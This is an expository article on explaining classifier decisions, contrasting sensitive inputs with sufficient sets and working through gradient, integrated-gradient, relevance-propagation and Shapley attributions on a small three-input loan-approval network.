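# Input sensitivity and decision support: finding which inputs determine a classifier's decision, and the limits of gradients on discrete inputs

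## What does it mean for an input to determine a decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of trained machine learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". When the classifier is a neural network, nobody wrote down the rule it uses. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs are mostly right, so a person who wants to know why a particular email went to spam has to work out the reason afterwards.

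The network computes a real-valued score for each class, and a simple last step turns the scores into a decision, usually by picking the highest one or by comparing a single score with a threshold. An input can affect the score without affecting the decision. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a toy classifier with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that computes 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 and outputs class 1 if the sum reaches 0.5. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 0.6. Changing only x2 to 0 lowers the score to 0.5 and leaves the decision the same, while changing only x1 to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and changes the decision.

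The inputs of this toy are discrete: each takes one of finitely many values. Bits, words and the four letters of DNA are also discrete, whereas a temperature can rise by any amount, however small. Neural networks do arithmetic on real numbers, so a discrete value needs a numerical form. One-hot encoding writes it as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The DNA letter A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and replacing A by C changes two entries at once. A network can also compute with a vector such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but it corresponds to no letter. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token an embedding, a long vector of real numbers learned in training. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, count word embeddings among the domains that people cannot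 interpret, so an explanation of a language model's decision has to be given in terms of the words.

### Sensitivity and support

Someone who asks which inputs mattered to a decision may be asking about sensitivity or about support. An input is sensitive if changing it alone changes the decision. A set of inputs supports the decision, and is called a sufficient set, if keeping those inputs fixed guarantees the decision however the others change.

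*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) gives an everyday example of support. A classifier judges a patient, Susan, to be susceptible to a disease, and a sufficient reason for this decision is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. Any patient who shares those two facts gets the same result, whatever else is in the record. The sufficient reason doesn't establish whether Susan's result would change if her blood type were different, because the classifier may reach the same decision on other grounds.

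Montavon and colleagues made a similar distinction for image classifiers. They say that sensitivity analysis of a car detector shows which changes to a picture would raise or lower its score for "car", but leaves open the more basic question of why the picture got a high score in the first place. They answer the basic question by dividing the score among the pixels, which differs from finding a sufficient set. Their criticism that sensitivity analysis explains a variation in the output, but not the output itself, still applies.

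Authors use different terms. Mothilal and Tan speak of the necessity and sufficiency of an input's value. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) link the question "why?" to sufficient sets of inputs, and "why not?" to sets of inputs that can change the decision if altered.

### A classifier with three inputs

Three bits are enough to make the two questions come apart. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use the following function to illustrate how a neural network can carry out a logical rule:

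Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3

For inputs no greater than 1, the network they give for Φ simplifies to

F(x) = 1 − r(x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1)), where r(z) = max(z, 0).

The function r is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The inner unit, r(x1 + x2 − 1), is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The outer unit subtracts this from x3, so it is positive only when x3 is 1 and the inner unit is 0, which is the only case where F is 0. When the inputs are bits, F is always 0 or 1, so the score and the decision are the same.

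Suppose a lender approves loans by this rule, where x1 stands for a steady income, x2 for collateral and x3 for an unpaid debt on record. An applicant gets the loan if they have both a steady income and collateral, or if they have no unpaid debt. The last column of the truth table lists the sensitive inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 AND x2 | NOT x3 | Φ(x) = F(x) | Inputs that change Φ when flipped alone |
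|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1, x3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x2, x3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x1, x2 |

The applicant (1, 1, 0) has income and collateral and no unpaid debt, and the lender approves the loan. If the applicant lost only the income or only the collateral, having no unpaid debt would still secure the loan. If the applicant instead had an unpaid debt, income and collateral together would still secure the loan. No single flip changes the decision, so a search for sensitive inputs finds none.

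Yet the decision does have grounds. When x3 is 0, the output is 1 whatever x1 and x2 are, so x3 alone is a sufficient set. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the output is 1 whatever x3 is, so x1 and x2 together are another. Neither x1 nor x2 is enough alone, since the decision would be a refusal if the other were absent and there were an unpaid debt. A test that changes one input at a time misses these grounds because the two sets are redundant, and each change leaves one of them intact. Getting a refusal requires flipping x3 along with x1 or x2.

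*FAME* (2026), a paper on computing sufficient sets for neural networks, has a three-input example with the same kind of redundancy, in which x1 alone is sufficient and so are x2 and x3 together. The example shows that a set can be minimal, meaning that removing any input destroys the guarantee, without being the smallest such set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that a decision may have a very large number of minimal sufficient sets.

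The two answers sometimes overlap only partly. Wäldchen and colleagues also describe a classifier of eight-bit strings that outputs 1 if the string contains three zeros in a row. Their example is 01000010, which has four zeros in a row. The first three of these form a sufficient set, as do the last three. Flipping either of the two inner zeros breaks every run of three and changes the decision, while flipping either of the outer two does not. The sensitive inputs are therefore the two inner zeros, which do not fix the decision on their own.

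This also happens outside toy examples. Mothilal and Tan studied models that predict income or credit risk from tables of personal data. They took the inputs ranked highest by two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the case in question, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. They then searched for altered cases with a different decision, either allowing only a top-ranked input to change or holding it fixed and changing the others. If the top inputs were sufficient, holding them fixed should have made a different decision impossible. On two of the three datasets, changing inputs outside the top three produced more reversals than changing any of the top three. The comparison somewhat favours the outside group, which may contain many more inputs and so offer more ways to reverse the decision. Still,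 Mothilal and Tan found that the top-ranked inputs were often neither necessary nor sufficient, so it is hard to read either ranking as a list of what determined the decision.

### Why people ask

One reason to find out which inputs determine a decision is to catch a classifier that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. This is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects the standard cases: an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss such shortcuts because the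 test data often contain the same tags and markers as the training data.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for shortcuts in clinical speech recordings, following up a result by Liu and colleagues, who had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one collection. Jouaiti and Ma trained tree-based classifiers on five collections, using the whole recording, the first second, or only the parts without speech. On TORGO, which contains speakers with and without the motor speech disorder dysarthria, one set of acoustic features gave an F1-score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 from silence and 0.82 from the full audio. But on a collection of Parkinson's recordings, the same features did worse from silence (0.59) than from the full audio (0.74). TORGO also has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set, so the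 0.08 gap between its two scores means very little.

If a classifier can predict the diagnosis from silence, the silence carries information about the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on full recordings may not use that information. Finding out whether it does requires examining how that classifier uses its own inputs. Jouaiti and Ma did this for TORGO with Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantity behind SHAP. Loudness features ranked highest, which could easily reflect the microphone or the room. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the F1-score was 0.83 and other acoustic features ranked highest. This suggests that loudness was important to the original classifier but not necessary for the task.

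Other people ask because they have to act on a decision or live with it. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) distinguish developers who debug a model from professionals who need to judge when to trust it and from affected people who want to contest it. They also describe a bank of more than 50 user questions, compiled from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. "How to be that" is about what would have to change to get a different prediction, which is a question of sensitivity. "How to still be this" is about what may change while the prediction stays the same, which is a question of support. The plain "why" covers both, since they list importance scores and rules that guarantee the prediction as ways to answer it.

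The difference between sensitive inputs and sufficient sets can be decisive for someone contesting a decision. Take the refused applicant (0, 0, 1), and suppose x2 records citizenship instead of collateral. The only sensitive input is the unpaid debt, so the useful advice is to pay it off. But the debt together with the lack of citizenship was enough for the refusal, and the applicant may well think this unlawful. The lender can correctly reply that the debt together with the lack of income was also enough. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses minimal sufficient sets to examine complaints of this kind. The example suggests some caution in doing so, because a procedure that returns only one set may return the one without citizenship.

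### One decision or a whole dataset

All of this concerns single decisions, but it is equally common to rank inputs by their importance over a whole dataset. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the paper behind the three-bit example, makes the same distinction when it contrasts its problem with feature selection, which looks for variables that are important independently of any one input.

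In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor uses a system that assesses patients' risk. The doctor wants an overview of the system when first learning to use it, and the reasons for a particular patient's assessment when treating that patient. The overview can be misleading about an individual patient. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) illustrates this with carrying a lighter, which may be an important feature on average because it correlates with smoking. For a non-smoker who carries a lighter, the same feature can push the prediction towards an error.

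The lender's rule behaves the same way. Its decision is sensitive to x3 for six of the eight possible applicants, and to x1 and x2 for two each, so a global ranking by sensitivity puts unpaid debt well ahead. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), however, debt makes no difference, and income and collateral determine the decision. Support also differs between a single applicant and all applicants. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient set as one that is sufficient for every possible input. For Φ, that set must contain all three bits, although x3 alone was enough for the applicant (1, 1, 0).

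## How do sensitivity methods score the inputs?

Sensitivity methods usually explain one output at a time. Given a trained network and an example, they return an attribution, which is a number for each input that is supposed to express its importance for that output. They use the score rather than the decision because only the score can change by small amounts. If there are several classes, the user picks one and the method explains that class's score.

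### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The partial derivatives for all the inputs form the gradient. Computing the gradient takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, can produce all of it in one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Backpropagation works backwards through the network, multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, and the same calculation can be continued to the inputs.

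Researchers used derivatives this way, under the name sensitivity analysis, long before deep learning became popular. Arras, Horn and colleagues trace the practice to a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos and colleagues in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). Montavon and colleagues list applications in medical diagnosis, ecology and predicting which chemicals cause mutations. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers and introduced the saliency map, a picture showing how strongly the score for one class responds to each pixel.

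Many authors square the derivative, which makes every attribution positive or zero. The squares add up to something definite:

Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, and the gradient's length is the steepest rate at which the score can rise from that point. Squared derivatives therefore divide the score's local variation among the inputs but do not explain its value, as Montavon and colleagues and Arras and colleagues both stress. For example, the squared derivatives of Mothilal and Tan's toy classifier, 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3, are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01. They sum to 0.18 for every input, while the score is 0.6 at (1, 1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0, 0).

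People often explain a linear model's output by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, as the natural counterpart for a neural network. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this product differs from the gradient alone, using a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05x1 + 10x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital if it goes into x2. But someone who put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2 will get $105,000 from x1 and only $10,000 from x2. The derivatives are useful for deciding what to change, while the products show how much each investment contributed to the total.

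For a nonlinear network, the products are an approximation. A first-order Taylor expansion around x predicts that setting every input to zero would lower the score by Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the products sum to roughly f(x) − f(0). Montavon and colleagues note that the sum is exactly f(x) in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). In such a network, f(tx) = t f(x) for every t ≥ 0, and differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

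Multiplying by the input is awkward for bits because an input coded as 0 always gets a score of 0. The gradient of the lender's network F at the refused applicant (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, −1), so gradient times input attributes the refusal entirely to the unpaid debt. Suppose the lender had recorded a clean history as 1 and a debt as 0, and adjusted the network to match. The network would make the same decisions, but this applicant would be (0, 0, 0), and gradient times input would give all three inputs a score of 0.

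### Saturation and SmoothGrad

The approved applicant (1, 1, 0) poses a different problem, because the gradient there is (0, 0, 0). In F(x) = 1 − r(x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1)), the inner unit outputs 1 at this input, so the outer unit receives 0 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0. Small changes to the inputs leave the outer unit switched off and F equal to 1. The squared gradient and gradient times input are therefore (0, 0, 0) too.

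Gradients can miss the contribution of important inputs when the score saturates, meaning that it reaches a flat region where its derivatives vanish. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They argue that an acceptable method must satisfy a condition they call sensitivity, which plain gradients violate. If two inputs differ in a single feature and get different outputs, an attribution that compares them must give that feature a non-zero value.

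Confident classifiers are especially prone to saturation. When a network turns its score into a probability p with the S-shaped sigmoid function, every derivative of p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.999. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) notes that most methods explain the score before this last step. That removes one cause of saturation, but units inside the network can still switch off, as the outer unit of F does.

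*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives saturation as one of two motives for a method called SmoothGrad. The other is that the derivatives of an image classifier fluctuate a lot between nearly identical images, which makes saliency maps look grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed making n copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging their saliency maps:

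SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the method's inventors got sharper maps when σ was 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that with many copies the average approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed score, f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)], so SmoothGrad measures the sensitivity of a blurred version of the network. This interpretation does not hold if users average absolute values instead. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also gives some copies values outside the valid range, making them images that could not occur, and puts the share of noise this adds to the maps at up to 12.62%.

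When the inputs are bits, almost every noisy copy is invalid because it no longer consists of zeros and ones. SmoothGrad does give non-zero scores for F at (1, 1, 0), but they are very small. If σ is 0.2, about two copies in a thousand land outside the flat region, and the averages are roughly 0.002 for x1 and x2 and −0.002 for x3.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation more directly. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b, a reference input such as an all-black image, and accumulates the derivatives along the straight line from b to x:

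IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input i moves. For the one-input network above, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output.

In general, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the score at each point of the line. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(b), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Completeness also guarantees the sensitivity condition, because if only one input differs from the baseline, that input must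 receive the entire difference in score.

Take the approved applicant (1, 1, 0) and compare them with (0, 0, 1), a refused applicant who differs in every respect. The points on the line are (t, t, 1 − t), and F passes through three stages:

| Part of the line | F | ∂F/∂x1 | ∂F/∂x2 | ∂F/∂x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 1/2 | t | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| t from 1/2 to 2/3 | 3t − 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| t from 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

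Until t = 1/2, the inner unit is off, so only the falling debt, x3, raises the score. Then the inner unit switches on, and the changes in all three inputs raise the score until the outer unit switches off at t = 2/3. Both x1 and x2 rise by 1 along the line and have a derivative of 1 over a sixth of it, so each gets 1/6. The input x3 falls by 1 and has a derivative of −1 over two-thirds of the line, so it gets 2/3. The total is 1, as completeness requires.

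With the all-zero baseline (0, 0, 0), which many programs use by default, the line to the same applicant consists of the points (t, t, 0), and F equals 1 at all of them. The derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are zero along this line, and x3 does not change, so its attribution is zero whatever its derivative. Integrated gradients thus give all three inputs an attribution of zero.

Both results are correct. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), the user is asking why this applicant got a loan when someone with no income, no collateral and an unpaid debt would not have. With (0, 0, 0), the user is comparing the applicant with someone who has no income, collateral or debt. That person gets the loan too, so there is no difference to explain. Because the baseline is part of the question, an attribution reported without one is incomplete. Using the average applicant, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), is still a choice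 of baseline. It compares the applicant with someone who could not exist, and it gives every input a score of 1/6.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal. They argue that a low score is not enough, because someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions could reflect the change. They use a black image for vision and an embedding of all zeros for text. The zero embedding does not correspond to a valid word, and neither do most points between it and a real word's embedding. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the zero vector, being the shortest, represents the least important input.

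Two applications suggest that the method can be useful in practice. In a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the attributions showed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question, an obvious accident of the training data. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. Further investigation showed that the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with that about pairs of atoms. In both cases the attributions gave researchers something specific to investigate, which is a more modest use than identifying what a decision was based on.

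### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also tries to divide up the score, but it uses the structure of the network instead of a path between two inputs. It passes the score back from the output one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where everything that flows into a junction also flows out. If every unit conserves relevance, the attributions of the inputs sum to f(x).

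Biases complicate this. At (1, 1, 0) the outer unit of F outputs 0, so the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant 1 in the formula. In the version of the method that Ancona and colleagues analyse, this constant receives all the relevance, and the inputs get (0, 0, 0). Arras and colleagues divide each bias equally among the inputs to its unit. If we ignore a small term that they add for numerical stability, their rule passes a relevance of 1 to the outer unit, then to the inner unit, and then splits it equally between x1 and x2. The inputs get (1/2, 1/2, 0), although the absence of debt, x3 = 0, was enough to secure the loan.

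DeepLIFT, a related method, instead passes back the difference between the score and a baseline's score. For each unit, it uses the change in output divided by the change in weighted sum, rather than the slope at one point that a gradient uses. For the applicant (1, 1, 0) and the baseline (0, 0, 1), it gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). This result is complete, like that of integrated gradients, but divides the total differently.

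Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can score the inputs differently for two networks that compute the same function. For example, r(r(x1) − 1 − r(x2)) and r(r(x1 − 1) − r(x2)) give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT attributes (1.5, −0.5) to the inputs of the first and (2, −1) to those of the second, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the name "implementation invariance" for the property that LRP and DeepLIFT lack. Its absence is a serious defect if the user wants to know about the classifier's behaviour, since networks that behave identically should then have identical explanations.

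LRP can still do well in practice. Arras and colleagues compared it with squared gradients on a network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 80% accuracy. The network represents each word by 300 numbers, so they added up 300 scores to get one score per word. They then deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero. When they deleted the highest-scoring words first from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with either method than with random deletion, and fastest with LRP. For misclassified posts, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. This raised accuracy with LRP, because its negative scores marked words that counted against the correct topic. Squared gradients are never negative, and their lowest values marked words that mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The test somewhat favours LRP, because LRP implicitly compares each word with zero, the same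 value used for deletion.

### Leaving inputs out

Replacing an input and recording the change in the score requires no derivatives at all. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of an image, and the technique is known as occlusion. When it replaces inputs singly, it is also known as leave-one-out:

LOOᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

If the replacement is an allowed value, every altered input still consists of allowed values, which is an advantage for bits and letters, but the combination may be unusual. The result also depends on how large a part the user removes. When Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, its main subject stood out in the scores only with the larger squares.

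Leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0) for the applicant (1, 1, 0), since no single replacement changes F. The saturation here comes from the redundancy between the applicant's two sufficient sets, not from derivatives.

Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, address this by measuring the effect of each input when various sets of other inputs are present. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the inputs in S are known and the others are missing. The Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

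φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in the expected score when i is revealed. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the values sum to v of all the inputs minus v of none, interchangeable inputs get equal values, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of their values.

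To apply the formula to F, someone has to decide what a missing input means. Suppose each missing bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Five of the eight possible applicants get a loan, so v(∅) = 5/8. Knowing only that x1 = 1 raises this to 3/4, and so does knowing only that x2 = 1. Every set that contains x3, or both x1 and x2, has a value of 1. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two, so

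φ1 = 1/3 × (3/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/12

φ3 = 1/3 × (1 − 5/8) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) = 5/24

and φ2 equals φ1 by symmetry. The total is 3/8, which is the difference between this applicant's score of 1 and the average score of 5/8. The sets with a value of 1 are exactly the sufficient sets, but the formula averages over all sets, and whether the resulting numbers are a good guide to which inputs are relevant is a matter of dispute.

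Shapley values depend on the assumption made about missing inputs. Suppose that half of all applicants have both income and collateral, the other half have neither, and debt is equally common in both groups. Then v(∅) is 3/4. Learning that the applicant has an income also reveals that they have collateral, so knowing any one of the three inputs raises the expected score to 1. All three Shapley values become 1/12, so x3 no longer has the highest value, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

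Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running disagreement over which assumption to use. Janzing and colleagues favour filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones, because the alternative confuses correlation with influence. In the example above, the alternative gives x1 credit for what it reveals about x2. Aas and colleagues reply that independent filling tests the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant with income but no collateral. I see no way to settle this in general, because someone debugging the lender's network may well care about impossible applicants, while someone studying its effect on real applicants may not.

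Users can also fill in the missing inputs from a single baseline. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), the Shapley values of F are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), the same as integrated gradients. The methods agree here partly by chance, because Shapley values use routes from the baseline to the input that change one coordinate at a time, with one route for each ordering of the inputs, while integrated gradients change all the coordinates together. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the results can differ for min(x1, x2). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to x1, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

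### What the scores cost

The methods need very different amounts of computation. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the sum should equal f(x) − f(b), so the user can compare the two and add points if they differ. Leave-one-out takes one forward pass for each input, plus one for the original.

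Calculating exact Shapley values requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, which means eight sets for the lender and over a million for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. In practice, programs estimate the values by sampling random orderings of the inputs, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Sampling can still be slow, because a single ordering of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes about 10,000 evaluations.

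| Method, applied to F at (1, 1, 0) | Comparison | x1 | x2 | x3 | Passes for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nearby points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | zeros, implicitly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 backward |
| Leave-one-out | one input replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | n + 1 forward |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | typically 20–300 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 1) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | typically 20–300 |
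| DeepLIFT | (0, 0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 backward |
| Shapley values | independent random bits | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 2ⁿ sets |

### How the methods are related

Ancona and colleagues showed that several of these methods have the same form: the input's difference from its baseline, multiplied by a slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at x. Leave-one-out with a zero baseline uses the average slope as one input moves from zero to its value, and integrated gradients use the average slope as all the inputs move together. LRP and DeepLIFT use a modified chain rule that replaces each unit's derivative with a ratio. For LRP, this ratio is the unit's output divided by its weighted sum. In a ReLU unit, the ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the standard version of LRP is identical to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear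 units are ReLUs.

Ancona and colleagues also proposed a test called Sensitivity-n. An attribution passes if, for every set of n inputs, the attributions in the set sum to the change in the score when all n are removed together. Leave-one-out passes for n = 1 by definition, and integrated gradients pass when n is the total number of inputs, because that case is the same as completeness. They proved that the methods they studied pass for every n only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same attributions. The applicant (1, 1, 0) shows why. Suppose that removing an input means replacing it with its value from (0, 0, 1). Removing any one input doesn't change the score, so every attribution must be 0 to pass for n = 1. Removing all three changes the score by 1, so the same attributions must sum to 1 to pass for n = 3.

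Since no method can attribute the score perfectly, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. They drew 100 random sets of inputs of each size and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the network's score when those inputs were removed, averaged over 1,000 examples per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Leave-one-out did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint effect of many inputs, and usually agreed closely with each other, except in a recurrent network that multiplies the outputs of its units together. All the methods gave nearly the same results on one shallow network for film reviews, which suggests that the network was adding up the effects of individual words. On Inception V3, a large image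 classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

These experiments measure how well attributions predict changes in the classifier's score when inputs are set to zero. They don't measure whether the inputs with the highest attributions are enough to determine the decision, and a method could do well on one test and badly on the other.

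Disagreement between methods has since become a research topic. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Koenen and Wright argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. They sort the methods into four groups and illustrate the differences with a network trained on data from Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, where X2 has a mean of 2.

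| Group | Examples | What the numbers describe | Average attribution for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | gradient, SmoothGrad | response to small changes | about 1 |
| Fixed-reference | gradient times input, LRP | approximate division of the score itself | about 2 |
| Reference-based | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | difference from a chosen baseline | about 2 from zero, about 0 from the mean |
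| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | difference from the average output | about 0 |

DeepSHAP and expected gradients are approximations to Shapley values that average the results of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients over many baselines.

Koenen and Wright then generated data in which each of 12 variables makes a known, separate contribution to the outcome. They trained networks on it and correlated the attributions with the true contributions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad correlated poorly, and often negatively for variables with only two values. Gradient times input was adequate for linear effects but poor for nonlinear ones. The Shapley-based methods did well throughout, as did the reference-based methods when given a suitable baseline. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

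That conclusion holds for their data, but the study's design makes it hard to generalise. When every variable contributes separately, changing the baseline only adds a constant to each variable's attributions, which does not affect correlation. When variables interact, as they do in F, changing the baseline can alter the attributions in more complicated ways. For example, the ratio of the applicant's attributions for x1 and x3 is one to four with the baseline (0, 0, 1) and one to one with (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they did not study interactions or correlated variables.

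Plain gradients did much better in another experiment by Koenen and Wright, in which only 10 of the 20 variables affected the outcome. They checked whether the 10 largest attributions for each case belonged to those 10 variables. For linear effects and for variables with four categories, the gradient separated the variables that mattered from the rest almost perfectly. This makes sense because a network that has learned to ignore a variable has a derivative near zero for it everywhere. A variable that the network uses may still contribute almost nothing in a particular case because its value is close to the baseline.

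## How do discrete methods find the support of a decision?

Discrete methods look for a sufficient set, meaning inputs that are enough to fix the decision, instead of a ranking. Koenen and Wright could look at the ten largest attributions because they had made the data and knew that ten variables mattered. With a real classifier, nobody knows where to cut the ranking, and the scores don't show whether the inputs above the cut are sufficient.

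### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let v be the case to explain, κ(v) the classifier's decision on it, and N the set of all its inputs, each with a finite list of allowed values. A set S of inputs is sufficient if

for every allowed x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S implies κ(x) = κ(v).

A set C can change the decision if

there is an allowed x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

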